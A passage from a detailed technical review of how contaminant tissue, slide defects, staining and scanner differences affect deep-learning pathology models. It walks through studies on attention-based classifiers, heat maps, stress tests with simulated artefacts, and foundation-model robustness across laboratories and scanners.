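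This can happen because the attention network learns which patches to weight highly from the training slides alone. If those slides contain almost no bladder, a prostate model is almost never corrected for giving bladder a high weight. The weight it gives bladder is therefore a side effect of what it learned about prostates, and so is whether bladder falls above or below the threshold. That would account for the opposite errors in the arteriopathy model.

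The training slides probably contained some foreign tissue, though, because they came from an ordinary hospital archive. If about 3% of slides carry a contaminant, around 50 of the roughly 1,600 training slides for arteriopathy did. Those were most likely too few and too varied for a model to learn to ignore foreign tissue in general.

Irmakci and colleagues used t-SNE, which reduces long vectors to two dimensions, to plot how a model represented the patches of one healthy placental slide. The slide's pooled vector lay close to the boundary between diseased and healthy patches. Most of the added bladder patches fell among the diseased ones, and with 10% bladder the pooled vector moved into the diseased group too. The plot fits the arithmetic above, but it shows a single slide, and t-SNE distorts distances.

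The exponential causes much of the error in the worked example, because it turns a difference of 2 between logits into a sevenfold difference between weights. In *ASMIL*, Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026) also blame it for models putting nearly all their attention on a few patches, a related fault. They suggest replacing it with a sigmoid, which levels off for high logits. In the first example, a sigmoid would give the ten bladder patches 15% of the attention, and the slide would stay negative, at −0.40. Nobody seems to have tested this against contamination. Their method uses the sigmoid only to guide training, and the finished model still uses the exponential.

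A model that keeps only the highest patch score is also vulnerable, because a single foreign patch that looks like cancer is enough to make it label the whole slide as cancer. Foreign tissue can't make such a model miss a tumour, though, because adding patches never lowers the highest score.

### What the heat map shows the pathologist

Irmakci and colleagues expect pathologists to work mainly with attention heat maps and much less with the final prediction. They regard any significant attention to foreign tissue as a critical failure, even when the prediction is right, because it shows that the model hasn't learned basic biology, such as the fact that prostate cancer does not arise in the bladder.

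That seems too strict. Umbilical cord was among the tissues that the gestational age model weighted most heavily, but it caused no significant errors, so the estimate would still be good even though the map would look odd.

An odd map can help a pathologist catch a false positive. In one prostate case with 10% bladder tissue, three of the four most heavily weighted patches were bladder. A pathologist who checked those patches would have a good chance of recognising the bladder tissue and dismissing the alarm. False negatives are more worrying because the map highlights the foreign tissue instead of the disease, and no alarm prompts a closer look.

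Bright areas on an attention map can be normal tissue, even on uncontaminated slides. *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology* describes a model that gave high attention to normal bowel lining on slides it correctly classified as normal. Cancer had affected almost all of the lining on the tumour slides in its training data, so normal lining was good evidence that a slide was free of cancer. A pathologist who assumed that bright areas were suspicious would misread this map.

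The model's answer may not depend on the bright patches, either. In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) tested this on nine datasets with nine kinds of model. If a model relies on the patches it weights most heavily, it should give the same answer from those patches alone and do much worse without them. Keeping only the top patches lowered the F1 score, averaged over the categories, by 0.078, while removing them changed it by only 0.033. So the top patches were not enough to reproduce the models' performance, and most of that performance did not depend on them.

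Part of this has a harmless explanation. A large tumour can fill hundreds of patches, so a model that loses a few still has the rest. Li and Su found this kind of redundancy in BRACS, a public collection of breast slides. On 73% of the slides, they found at least two separate groups of eight patches that each gave nearly the same prediction as the whole slide. Eight patches chosen at random almost never did. The attention ranking puts all such groups into one list, so a pathologist can't tell from the map whether one group supports the model's prediction or several do.

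Their test measures what affects the model's output, not whether a pathologist would agree with the model. They were also arguing for their own replacement method, which picks out supporting patches directly, and they did not test contaminated slides. Still, the finding suggests a simple way to check whether a suspected floater changed the model's answer, by removing its patches and running the model again. This is more reliable than judging by how bright the fragment looks on the map.

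Attention maps can also change during training. Across four attention methods and two public datasets, Ye and colleagues found that the weights for the same slide kept shifting with each pass through the training data, without settling. A pathologist could therefore see different maps from two copies of a model saved a few passes apart, and the copies might give the same floater very different weights.

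### Errors that researchers found by accident

Before the Northwestern experiment, researchers had occasionally found foreign tissue when reviewing their models' mistakes. In the clearest case, from Japan, Naito, Tsuneki and colleagues (2021) tested a model on 120 needle biopsies of the pancreas, 34 of them cancer-free, in *A deep learning model to detect pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma*. The model raised one false alarm, caused by stomach glands that the needle had picked up on its way to the pancreas.

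This model used the highest patch score and had no attention network. Its training data also included stray surface tissue, in a broad "background" category that pathologists had marked as not cancer. The team thought the data contained too few of these fragments for the model to learn from. They are common in this procedure, so a developer could collect many more.

Irmakci and colleagues found two more cases in earlier papers, both involving lymph nodes. Liu and colleagues reported that one floater among 80 slides led their model to diagnose spread of breast cancer. Campanella and colleagues had a false positive from a benign inclusion, a small piece of harmless tissue that had grown inside the node, so no laboratory error was involved.

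A model can handle other faults well and still be vulnerable to floaters. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* (2018) reports that LYNA, a detector of breast cancer in lymph nodes, was unaffected by air bubbles, poor staining and too long in formalin. These faults change how the patient's own tissue looks. A floater adds another patient's cells, and if those cells are cancerous, a detector that works well on single patches can be expected to flag them.

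Irmakci and colleagues suggest, based on the earlier cases, that false positives from foreign tissue may be endemic in cancer detection. Those cases show that the problem occurs on real slides and is not limited to models that use attention pooling. But none of the teams reported how many contaminated slides their models got right, so we can't tell from these cases how common the problem is.

### How far the results reach

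The experiment is convincing evidence that foreign tissue can mislead an attention model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a hospital or which tissues are dangerous.

The largest numbers come from unusual tissue. The bladder slide was a tumour, so the prostate model may have been reacting to features that tumours share. "Prostate cancer" was still the wrong answer, but normal bladder lining might have caused far fewer errors, and only a minority of the contaminants in the surveys were tumour. The prostate contaminant was also unusual, because a surgeon had removed it with a laser. *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens*, a 2026 study of a model trained on needle biopsies, found that false positives were particularly common in tissue from this laser operation, partly because of changes the laser had made.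 Some of the effect of "prostate" on the placenta models could therefore come from laser damage, but with one slide per tissue, nobody can separate that damage from the effect of the prostate tissue itself.

Irmakci and colleagues accept that other slides would probably give different results, and argue that this unpredictability is the problem. That is a fair warning to developers, but it also means that the study's ranking of dangerous tissues, with bladder and prostate at the top, may not hold for other slides.

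The study's margins of error are narrow, such as 51 plus or minus 2.7 false positives, but they only cover ten random draws from the same bladder slide. They don't include differences between bladder slides, or between models trained on other patients. Real floaters would also vary more than the random draws did. A random draw takes patches from all over the contaminant slide, whereas a floater is one piece whose patches mostly look alike, so some floaters might be harmless while others consist almost entirely of the worst kind of patch. The experiment also didn't include fragments that were folded, out of focus or on top of the patient's tissue, as real ones can be.

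The 97% figure needs the most care because the team found those ten patches by using the model's own attention weights to search a whole slide. The patches did not have to be adjacent, and a floater is unlikely to contain just those ten. The figure shows how little tissue can overturn a diagnosis, but gives almost no information about how often that happens. The rise from 20 to 51 false positives with randomly chosen bladder tissue is a better guide to everyday risk.

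By a rough calculation, this model would raise about 64 false alarms in 1,000 cancer-free biopsies without added tissue. If 3% of those biopsies carried a floater, and every floater were as harmful as 10% bladder, there would be about three more. Bladder was the most harmful tissue tested, so the assumption is pessimistic about tissue type, but a large floater on a small biopsy could do more harm. Accidental floaters would then cause a small share of the model's errors, though these errors would be serious for the few patients affected. Predictable contaminants could matter much more, because they can be present on a large share of slides. Loose blood on placental slides is the clearest example in the study.

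The models are dated because they rely on general image encoders. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with a pathology foundation model or a product that hospitals can buy.

The outcome of such a repeat is hard to predict. A foundation model might help because it separates bladder from prostate more clearly, but training on prostate slides alone would still do little to stop bladder tissue from getting a high weight. The clearer separation could even place bladder tissue further from anything the attention network and classifier had learned to handle.

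The experiment would be easy to repeat for a team that already has a trained model and its stored feature vectors. The team would only need slides of other tissues, preferably many of each kind, both healthy and diseased. Commercial products are harder to test this way because outsiders usually can't add feature vectors to them. They would have to use real contaminated slides or edit the images.

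## What do blur, dust, folds and other slide defects do to a model?

Most slide defects blur, cover or distort the patient's own tissue, and they are much more common than floaters. In *Patch-to-Global*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found at least one very large defect, covering around a million pixels or more, on 63.7% of the breast cancer slides they examined from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research archive. Many defects barely change a model's answer, but some make it miss a cancer, with no sign of the error on the screen.

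### The Cologne stress test

The most thorough early experiment was *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* (Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues, 2021). It tested a prostate cancer model that had been over 98% accurate on slides from outside its training data. The model sorts patches about 0.15 mm wide into tumour, benign glands, and tissue without glands, such as muscle and fat.

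The team assembled six test sets, including one from the model's own training slides as a control. Each had 50,000 tumour patches, 50,000 patches of benign glands and 20,000 patches without glands, and the model had classified every patch correctly. The team then used software to add one defect at a time to every patch, at increasing severity, and counted the resulting errors.

To simulate blur, the software replaced each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. At the slightest level the model missed 372 of the 50,000 tumour patches (0.7%), and at the next it missed 2,476 (5%). Pathologists still considered both levels tolerable. The 372 misses are odd, because the paper gives the filter's width as one pixel, and a one-pixel filter leaves an image unchanged. Either the width means something else or another step, such as re-saving the image, caused those errors. The figure of 2,476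 is more reliable because it came from a three-pixel filter, which does blur the image.

| Change to every patch | F1 score afterwards (1.0 before) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic thread, with blur around it | down to 0.92 |
| JPEG compression, down to a quality setting of 15% | above 0.95 |
| Elastic deformation (stretched or squashed tissue) | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| Random rotation | above 0.976 |
| Grease drop from a fingerprint | below 0.98 |
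| Mirror-image flip | above 0.98 |

If missed tumours caused the whole drop to 0.92, threads made the model miss about 7,400 of the 50,000 tumour patches, or 15%.

Rotating a patch doesn't change the tissue or the diagnosis, but in the worst dataset it lowered F1 to just above 0.976. The 2,476 tumours missed at the second blur level would by themselves lower F1 to 0.975. Some of these errors therefore probably come from patches that the model had only just classified correctly, and that almost any change would make it misclassify. Slight blur may be no worse for this model than rotation, but threads and heavier blur clearly are.

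Dust and scratches show up as dark spots. Model performance fell further as the number of spots increased, and the largest type of spot reduced it most. Squamous cells are flat cells that often get onto prostate slides during processing and lie on top of the patient's tissue. Even a single cluster of them reduced performance slightly.

Compression did little harm over a wide range. Scanners commonly save images at a quality setting of 80%. The model's accuracy began to fall when the setting was lowered to 75%, but collapsed only below 15%. People generally can't see the difference between 30% and 90%, so a pathologist wouldn't notice if someone lowered the setting to save storage space.

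Raising the brightness or contrast in software had an unusually strong effect on the results for one dataset. The team traced this to the scanner, which its operator had adjusted until the slides looked good to them. All the other datasets came from scanners with the manufacturer's calibration. Adjusting a scanner to suit the human eye can evidently make a model less tolerant of changes in brightness or contrast.

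### Hidden features and changed features

The team used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the parts of a patch that most influenced the model's answer, to find out how the errors arose. Threads, dark spots, grease and squamous cells covered features that the model would otherwise have used, but the model did not treat them as signs of anything. Blur similarly removed detail from the areas the model relied on, which stayed roughly the same even after its answer had switched from tumour to benign.

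Elastic deformation and altered staining changed which areas the model relied on. Deformation also produced more false positives than any other defect, perhaps because stretching a benign gland can create features the model associates with cancer. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the published heat maps show only one or two example patches per defect.

A specialist pathologist also reviewed the patches that the model got wrong because of blur. The missed tumours included patches containing a single cancerous gland or less, and cancers that closely resemble normal glands. False alarms came from inflammation, debris inside glands, gaps around glands, and changes that can precede cancer. Tissue without glands almost never caused a false alarm, whatever the defect.

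Overall, the defects caused slightly more missed tumours than false alarms. As with floaters, missed tumours are the worse error, because the slide looks like one that the model has correctly cleared. Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues call this failing silently. Focus is a particular worry because guidelines set no objective limit for blur, so pathologists decide whether an image is sharp enough. The model began to miss tumours in images that they would still accept.

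### Limits of the stress test

The baseline F1 was 1.0 because the team had removed every patch that the model got wrong. A defect could therefore only lower the score, even if it would also have corrected some of the removed mistakes. Because the model is over 98% accurate, such corrections could have offset only about two percentage points, which matters for the slightest blur but hardly for threads. The software also damaged every patch, whereas a real thread crosses only a few.

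The team left out folds because they are hard to imitate, and pen marks because laboratories normally scan diagnostic slides before a pathologist can write on them. Wang, Kaplan and colleagues tested both in *Stress testing pathology models with generated artifacts* (2021). Their software imitated a fold by copying a strip of tissue and laying it over the patch twice. They tested seven kinds of defect on two models, one that classifies lung cancers and another that labels every pixel of a kidney slide.

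The lung model's AUC fell only slightly. Altered stains, folds, marker lines and unevenly cut sections harmed its performance most, and the first three were also the worst for the kidney model. Bubbles and tears mattered less on average, but defects could also cause errors outside the damaged spot. In one kidney patch, a tear made the model relabel a whole area of tubules as glomeruli, the kidney's filters.

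The kidney model sometimes labelled folds and marker lines "miscellaneous", a class whose training examples included specks of stain. Having this extra class sometimes kept the model from predicting the wrong tissue.

These drops look milder than those in the Cologne study, but the two studies are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues probably tested the lung model partly on its own training slides, and in the Cologne study every defect hurt performance less on the training slides than on the others. Wang and colleagues also relied mainly on AUC, which can stay high when accuracy drops sharply. When Lee and colleagues added simulated bubbles to test images of breast tissue in four diagnostic categories, the accuracy of one older network, ResNet50, fell from 86% to 61%, while its AUC fell only from 0.960 to 0.883.

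Pen marks may also cause problems during training. *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma* (2026), a study of nerve tumours, describes training slides in which pen marks remained around one tumour type and jagged "staircase" edges were most common in another. The test slides had blur and scanning faults instead, and the paper names this mismatch as a key reason for lower performance. A model trained on such slides could learn to associate ink with a particular tumour.

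Real folds would make a better test than simulated ones. For *GrandQC*, a 2024 quality-control tool, a laboratory technician deliberately folded tissue, trapped air bubbles, dropped threads and smeared fingerprints on a set of 318 glass slides. The developers used the slides to test whether software could find the defects. Running diagnostic models on slides scanned before and after this kind of damage would show how much the defects affect their results.

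### Do foundation models cope better?

The 2021 results come from older networks, and newer encoders tolerate moderate blur much better, at least for some tasks. Xiang, Liu and Rantalainen (2025), in *A mixture of experts (MoE) model to improve AI-based computational pathology prediction*, trained models to tell grade 1 from grade 3 breast cancers, the least and most aggressive-looking kinds, using slides from 916 patients. One model used a conventional network as its encoder and another used UNI, a pathology foundation model. Both combined the patches by attention pooling.

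When the team blurred every patch moderately, so that the loss of sharpness was obvious but some detail remained, the conventional model's AUC was 0.702 and UNI's was 0.928. When they blurred every patch so heavily that most structures disappeared, UNI's AUC fell to 0.577, which is close to guessing.

Heavily blurred slides still contained useful information, though. The team trained separate versions of the pooling network on images with different amounts of blur, and sent each patch to the version that matched its sharpness. With the same UNI encoder, this raised the AUC on heavily blurred slides from 0.577 to 0.879, so much of the loss on this task came from training without such images. On the 100 blurriest real slides for each task, the method helped with grading and with two of three protein markers.

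In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models with two conventional networks on single patches from four datasets. They applied eleven kinds of change at increasing strength and averaged the AUC over all strengths. The models tolerated blur, rotation, cropping and zooming best, with average AUCs of about 0.8 to 1.0. They did worst with noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression, with averages of about 0.4 to 0.6.

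That seems to reverse the Cologne findings, in which compression was fairly harmless and blur was not. But the software searched for the most damaging version of each change within a set limit, which doesn't happen in ordinary scanning. That search is how an average can fall below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The ranking also depends on the limit the team set for each change, so it is weak evidence of which defects matter most in a hospital. The comparison between models is more useful because the team tested every model the same way. Foundation models consistently beat the conventional networks, but those with more than about 300 to 600 million parameters were no more robust than smaller ones.

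The advantage may not extend to every task. Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*, classified single immune and other cells in images only 40 pixels wide, and found that foundation models resisted blur no better than small networks trained for the task. This was an unusually hard setting for foundation models, because the images used antibody stains instead of HE and the team had to enlarge them more than fivefold to fit the models.

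There is less evidence about folds. In *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026) used the feature vectors of an unaltered foundation model to detect defects, which worked well for blur, dark spots and pen marks but poorly for folds and blood. If an encoder's vectors do reflect a defect, the next network may learn to discount the defect, but it may also learn to treat it as a sign of disease.

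### From patches to the whole slide

Misclassifying a patch doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis, because a large tumour has many others. If slight blur makes a model miss 5% of a tumour's 400 patches, it still detects 380. When there are only four tumour patches, the chance of missing all of them is higher than the roughly 1 in 160,000 that independent errors would give at the same rate. One blurred area can cover all four, and the Cologne results suggest that patches with very little tumour are among the first that a model misses.

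A large amount of tumour can help protect a model against blur. In the breast grading experiment, the UNI model still reached an AUC of 0.861 when 80% of the patches were heavily blurred, 10% were moderately blurred and 10% were sharp or nearly so. The signs of a tumour's grade appear throughout the tumour, so a few good patches provide much of the information the model needs.

Results from an approved product are also fairly reassuring, though based on few slides. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) tested software that looks for a DNA-repair defect in bowel cancer and rules out patients who don't need a laboratory test for it. An automatic check found large blurred areas that pathologists had not noticed on 3% of the slides from one scanner. Replacing the blurred scans with new ones made no significant difference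 to the tool's overall performance.

But 3% of 600 slides is only about 18, too few to change an overall score much even if blur had badly affected them. The individual scores are more informative. For patients without the defect, the median score was 0.29 on the blurred scans and 0.21 on the new ones, with a threshold of about 0.20. For patients with the defect, the median hardly changed (0.55 and 0.56). Here blur mostly pushed scores towards an unnecessary laboratory test, which is the safer kind of error.

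Small tumours lack this protection. Lee and colleagues placed simulated bubbles over the tumour areas of lymph node slides with small deposits of breast cancer, and over areas of normal slides. The AUC of TransMIL, a model that also compares patches with one another, fell from 0.862 to 0.772. In one example, another model's attention spread away from the tumour and it classified the slide as normal. Air bubbles did not affect LYNA, the 2018 detector for the same task. Both results can be right, because bubbles do harm when they cover the only tumour on a slide rather than the tissue beside it.

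Discarding the damaged patches by replacing them with black squares lowered TransMIL's AUC further, to 0.594, partly because the squares hid tissue that had still been visible through the bubbles. The team's own tool, which fills the damaged area with tissue generated from the surroundings, brought the AUC back to 0.850. The tool is useful for research, but generated tissue is not evidence of what lay under the bubble. For a patient's diagnosis, a new coverslip and a second scan would be much safer.

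## How much does staining vary, and how much does it change a model's answers?

Staining and scanning affect the colour of every pixel, whereas a fold or a bubble damages only one part of a slide. Pathologists seem to handle a wide range of colours well. Models handle it less well, though foundation models are much better than older ones. In one test, an older network's accuracy fell from 82% on its own hospital's slides to 47% on slides from other hospitals, while the best foundation models lost 6 to 10 percentage points.

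Changing the stain alone usually has little effect on how well a current model ranks patients. Using a different scanner is a bigger concern because it can shift the model's scores. A hospital that relies on a fixed cut-off can then get different answers from the same glass slide.

### Where the colour comes from

Laboratories use different haematoxylin recipes, such as Harris and Gill, and stain slides for different lengths of time. Thicker sections hold more dye and look darker. Scanners also differ in colour response, compression and image processing.

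Staining varies from day to day even within one laboratory. *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging* describes a test in which Gray and colleagues stained the same tissue repeatedly. The ratio of haematoxylin to eosin differed by an average of 0.47% between slides from the same day and 8.32% between slides from different days. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2025), in *An international study of stain variability in histopathology*, cite almost the same figures but attribute them to the day of scanning. The day of staining seems more likely, because Gray's study was about measuring stains for laboratory quality control.

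Brightness is a poor measure of how much dye a slide contains, because each layer of dye absorbs a fraction of whatever light is left. Researchers therefore convert brightness to optical density (OD), using the Beer-Lambert law:

$$\mathrm{OD} = -\log\left(\frac{I}{I_0}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the pixel and $I_0$ is the brightness of clear glass, usually 255. With natural logarithms, a pixel of brightness 128, about half that of clear glass, has an OD of 0.69. Twice as much dye doubles the OD to 1.38 and halves the brightness again, to 64.

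By the same calculation, section thickness also affects brightness. If that pixel came from a 4-micron section, a 5-micron section with the same concentration of dye would have an OD of 0.86 and a brightness of 108.

The law describes light, but a scanner's software adjusts the colours before saving them. The OD of a saved pixel is therefore only an estimate of the amount of dye on the slide, and two scanners can give different estimates for the same slide.

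### Separating the two dyes

A colour pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so it also has three ODs. Haematoxylin absorbs a lot of red and green light, while eosin absorbs mostly green. The three numbers that describe how strongly a dye absorbs each colour are its stain vector. Schoenpflug and colleagues treat each pixel as a mixture:

$$\mathrm{OD} \approx p\,\mathbf{u} + q\,\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{r}$$

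Here $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the stain vectors of haematoxylin and eosin. The numbers $p$ and $q$ are the amounts of the two dyes, called intensities, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remainder not due to either dye.

Suppose haematoxylin has the vector (0.60, 0.72, 0.35) and eosin has (0.30, 0.85, 0.42). A pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin then has ODs of 0.75, 1.145 and 0.56. Its brightness values are about 120, 81 and 146, which is purple. Software reverses this calculation by estimating the two vectors from the colours on the slide, then working out the amount of each dye in every pixel.

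For most comparisons, one number per dye is enough to describe a slide's staining. Schoenpflug and colleagues use the 95th percentile of the dye's intensity across pixels, meaning that 95% of pixels have less. This measures well-stained tissue without letting a few extreme pixels, such as blood, distort the result.

They also measure the angle between the two stain vectors, which is about 19 degrees in the example. When the angle is small, the dyes have nearly the same colour, so nuclei differ from their surroundings mainly in darkness.

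### A survey of 247 laboratories

Dunn and colleagues measured how much staining differs between laboratories. UK NEQAS CPT, a British service that checks the quality of laboratories' work, sent unstained sections of cow intestine to 247 laboratories in several countries. Each laboratory stained its section with its routine method and sent it back. Pairs of trained assessors examined every slide under a microscope and scored it out of 10, and the team then scanned all the slides on the same scanner.

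The team compared each slide's average colour with the average of all 247 using a scale called ΔE, where 0 means identical and 100 means opposite. People notice a difference of 1 to 2 only if they look closely, but see a difference of 2 to 10 at a glance. Slides from 60% of the laboratories were within 2 of the average, 94% were within 5, and all were within 10. The team published an example from each end of the range, one 8.1 darker than the average and the other 6.5 lighter, so the two would look very different side by side.

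All 247 slides passed, and 69% of the laboratories scored 8 or more. Scores didn't correlate with how dark the haematoxylin was, and correlated only weakly with how dark the eosin was, with darker slides scoring slightly better. So a slide that experts consider excellent can still be far from the average colour. For oversight, this means that a pathologist's approval of a slide doesn't show that the model can handle it. The survey didn't run any AI models, so we can't tell from it which colour differences would cause errors.

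The true spread is hard to estimate from these figures. The sections came from four blocks with different mixtures of cells and connective tissue, which would have created some colour differences even with identical staining. But averaging the colour of a whole slide hides differences confined to one part of the tissue, such as the nuclei. All the laboratories belonged to a quality scheme, and Dunn and colleagues expect laboratories outside it to vary more.

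Laboratories have no agreed target colour for stains. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project*, a study of staining quality, notes that there are still no widely shared criteria for judging a stain. Dunn and colleagues had to use their participants' average as the reference. The Digital Pathology Association's *PV25 Schedule of Events* for October 2025 lists a talk on a repeat of the survey, with the question "is it time for standards?" in its title.

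### Stain or scanner?

The 247-laboratory survey used a single scanner, so it couldn't separate the effect of the scanner from that of the stain. PLISM, a public dataset released in 2024, makes this possible because it varies both. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the dataset's makers took thin sections from a block containing 46 types of human tissue, stained them with 13 protocols, and scanned each one on seven scanners, producing 91 matched images.

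Schoenpflug and colleagues used PLISM to measure how much each property varied. They left out two protocols that kept slides in haematoxylin overnight, which they considered unrealistic.

| Property | Average spread across staining protocols | Average spread across scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Haematoxylin intensity | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Eosin intensity | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Angle between the dyes | 1.9° | 3.7° |

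The spreads are standard deviations. Haematoxylin intensity depended slightly more on the staining protocol than on the scanner, while the angle between the dyes depended much more on the scanner. For eosin, the paper's text describes the scanner as the stronger influence, but its figures suggest that the staining protocol mattered slightly more, so it is safest to treat the two as tied.

A laboratory can adjust its staining protocol fairly easily but rarely replaces its scanner. A new scanner may noticeably change the colours in the laboratory's images even if the staff stain slides exactly as before.

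### Soft-tissue tumours from 74 hospitals

In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences affect diagnosis. They chose 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour, including rare cancers called sarcomas and harmless growths that resemble them. At least three specialist pathologists had reviewed each case using antibody stains and molecular tests.

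The team compared six foundation models with ResNet50, a conventional network. They trained a classifier for each on 835 slides that one specialist hospital in London had prepared and scanned. They tested the classifiers on 280 more slides from the same hospital and on 813 slides from 74 institutions. The 813 slides were scanned on the same make of scanner as the training slides.

The table gives the mean class accuracy, which averages the accuracies for the 14 tumour types so that a rare type counts as much as a common one.

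| Model | Same hospital | 74 institutions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 | 6.2 |
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 | 6.3 |
| PRISM | 0.882 | 0.811 | 7.1 |
| UNI-v2 | 0.939 | 0.842 | 9.7 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 | 17.4 |
| Google Path Foundation | 0.911 | 0.736 | 17.5 |
| ResNet50 | 0.821 | 0.466 | 35.5 |

Every model got significantly worse, and the conventional network did worst by far. Average accuracy also doesn't show the large differences between tumour types. The models stayed accurate on synovial sarcoma and two other types, but did poorly on nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma, which are both benign.

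Staining may not explain the whole fall, because the 813 slides came from different patients. The slides were from the specialist hospital's archive, but other hospitals had stained about 90% of them, so many were probably cases sent there for a second opinion. Such cases may well be harder than average. Other hospitals also fix, trim and cut tissue in their own ways. Adding 121 outside slides to the training set helped most of the models whose performance had fallen furthest. But those slides would have exposed the classifier to other hospitals' cases as well as their colours, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the fall was due to staining.

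Chai and colleagues also built a set of slides that could have isolated the effect of staining. They took one tumour of each type, cut 30 neighbouring sections from it, and sent one to each of 30 National Health Service laboratories to stain. They then used three scanners to produce 1,243 images. Unfortunately, they used this set only to study colours and feature vectors and did not report diagnostic accuracy, which would have been the cleanest test of real staining differences so far. They have promised to release the images, so someone else could run that test.

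The colour analysis agreed with PLISM, with stain vectors from the 30 laboratories grouping mainly by scanner and hardly at all by laboratory. In two-dimensional plots, UNI-v2's feature vectors formed a cluster for each diagnosis, with smaller clusters for each scanner inside it. TITAN produces one vector for each whole slide, and these vectors showed little grouping by scanner. Neither model's vectors grouped by laboratory.

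The clusters for each diagnosis are less impressive than they look, because each diagnosis in this set came from a single patient's tumour. The models may simply have produced similar vectors for nearly identical tissue.

In a separate experiment on scanner differences, the team scanned eight slides of each tumour type on three scanners, trained a classifier on each scanner's images, and tested all the classifiers on slides from the first scanner. UNI-v2 and TITAN did well whichever scanner produced the training images. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet50 were noticeably less accurate when the training images came from one of the other two scanners.

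Chai and colleagues conclude that scanner differences were a dominant cause of lost performance. Their scanner experiment supports this for some models, but scanner differences can't explain the drops in the table, because those slides came from the same make of scanner as the training slides.

### 306 models under simulated stains

Schoenpflug and colleagues recoloured the same slides in software, which avoided the problem of comparing different patients. Their models test bowel cancer slides for microsatellite instability, a sign of defective DNA repair. They trained 300 models on public slides from 591 patients, 100 for each of three encoders (UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 and Virchow2). Models for the same encoder differed in their random starting point, some training settings, and the patients and hospitals in their training data, which imitates the variety of models a hospital might be offered.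 The team added six models published by other groups and tested all 306 on slides from 738 patients in a separate collection.

For each test slide, the software separated the two dyes, changed their amounts or colours to match a real example from PLISM, and rebuilt the image. The four conditions were pale staining, dark staining, distinct dye colours and similar dye colours. The dark condition had nearly five times as much haematoxylin as the pale one. The dyes' colours were 15.9 degrees apart in the distinct condition and 5.0 degrees apart in the similar one. These values are extreme but realistic, since the unaltered test slides already covered almost the same range.

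| Condition | Median change in AUC (points) | Worst fall (points) | Models that did best here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | – | – | 65 |
| Pale | −0.50 | 4.50 | 30 |
| Dark | +0.12 | 4.36 | 127 |
| Distinct dye colours | −0.07 | 3.17 | 51 |
| Similar dye colours | −0.57 | 7.78 | 33 |

The typical model's AUC hardly changed across the five conditions, but the gap between a model's best and worst AUC ranged from 0.007 for the most stable model to 0.079 for the least stable. The largest single drop, 0.0778, occurred when the two dyes had similar colours.

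More models did best on dark slides than on the original ones, which is surprising for models that had never seen these slides. One reason may be that the software gave every slide the same intensity, removing the wide variation among the originals, which could make patients easier to compare. If so, the experiment fairly tests how models would perform in a laboratory that stains everything dark, but it could overestimate their performance in a laboratory whose staining changes from week to week.

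Accuracy predicted steadiness poorly. The paper's abstract gives a correlation of −0.22 between a model's AUC and the size of its gap, while the results section gives −0.28 for what appears to be the same comparison. Either way, more accurate models were only slightly steadier, and accuracy accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in steadiness. The link was stronger among models built on UNI2-h (−0.51) and not significant among those built on H-Optimus-1.

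Ten models had an AUC above 0.90 and a gap below 0.03. Seven of them used UNI2-h and had gaps of 0.009 to 0.013, while the other three had gaps of 0.020 to 0.024. All ten had almost the same AUC, so a buyer comparing them on accuracy alone could not have identified the steadier ones.

The simulation changes only colour, not thickness, sharpness or anything else that differs between laboratories, and it doesn't model blood or dead tissue well. This is probably partly why the effects are so much smaller than those in Chai and colleagues' study. The tasks also differ, and choosing among 14 tumours gives a model more ways to be wrong than answering yes or no. AUC can also miss a kind of error that accuracy picks up.

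### The same order but different answers

Shifting every score by the same amount leaves the AUC unchanged but can change the model's answers at a fixed cut-off. Suppose a model scores four healthy and four diseased slides from one scanner, with a cut-off of 0.50. A second scanner raises every score by 0.20, and a third lowers every score by 0.15.

| Scanner | Healthy slides | Diseased slides | False alarms | Missed | AUC |
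|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Third | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 | 0 | 2 | 0.94 |

The second scanner causes two false alarms, and the third makes the model miss half the diseased slides.

Real scanners have a similar effect. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned each of 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners, so any difference between images of the same slide came from the scanner. They tested 13 pathology encoders and a general image network, using classifiers trained on public slides to predict tumour grade and three protein markers.

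The AUC was mostly similar across scanners, although one scanner gave consistently lower results for grade. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners, and the size of the shift depended on the encoder. Two scanners of the same model gave nearly identical probabilities, which suggests that the shifts came from scanner design rather than random variation between scans.

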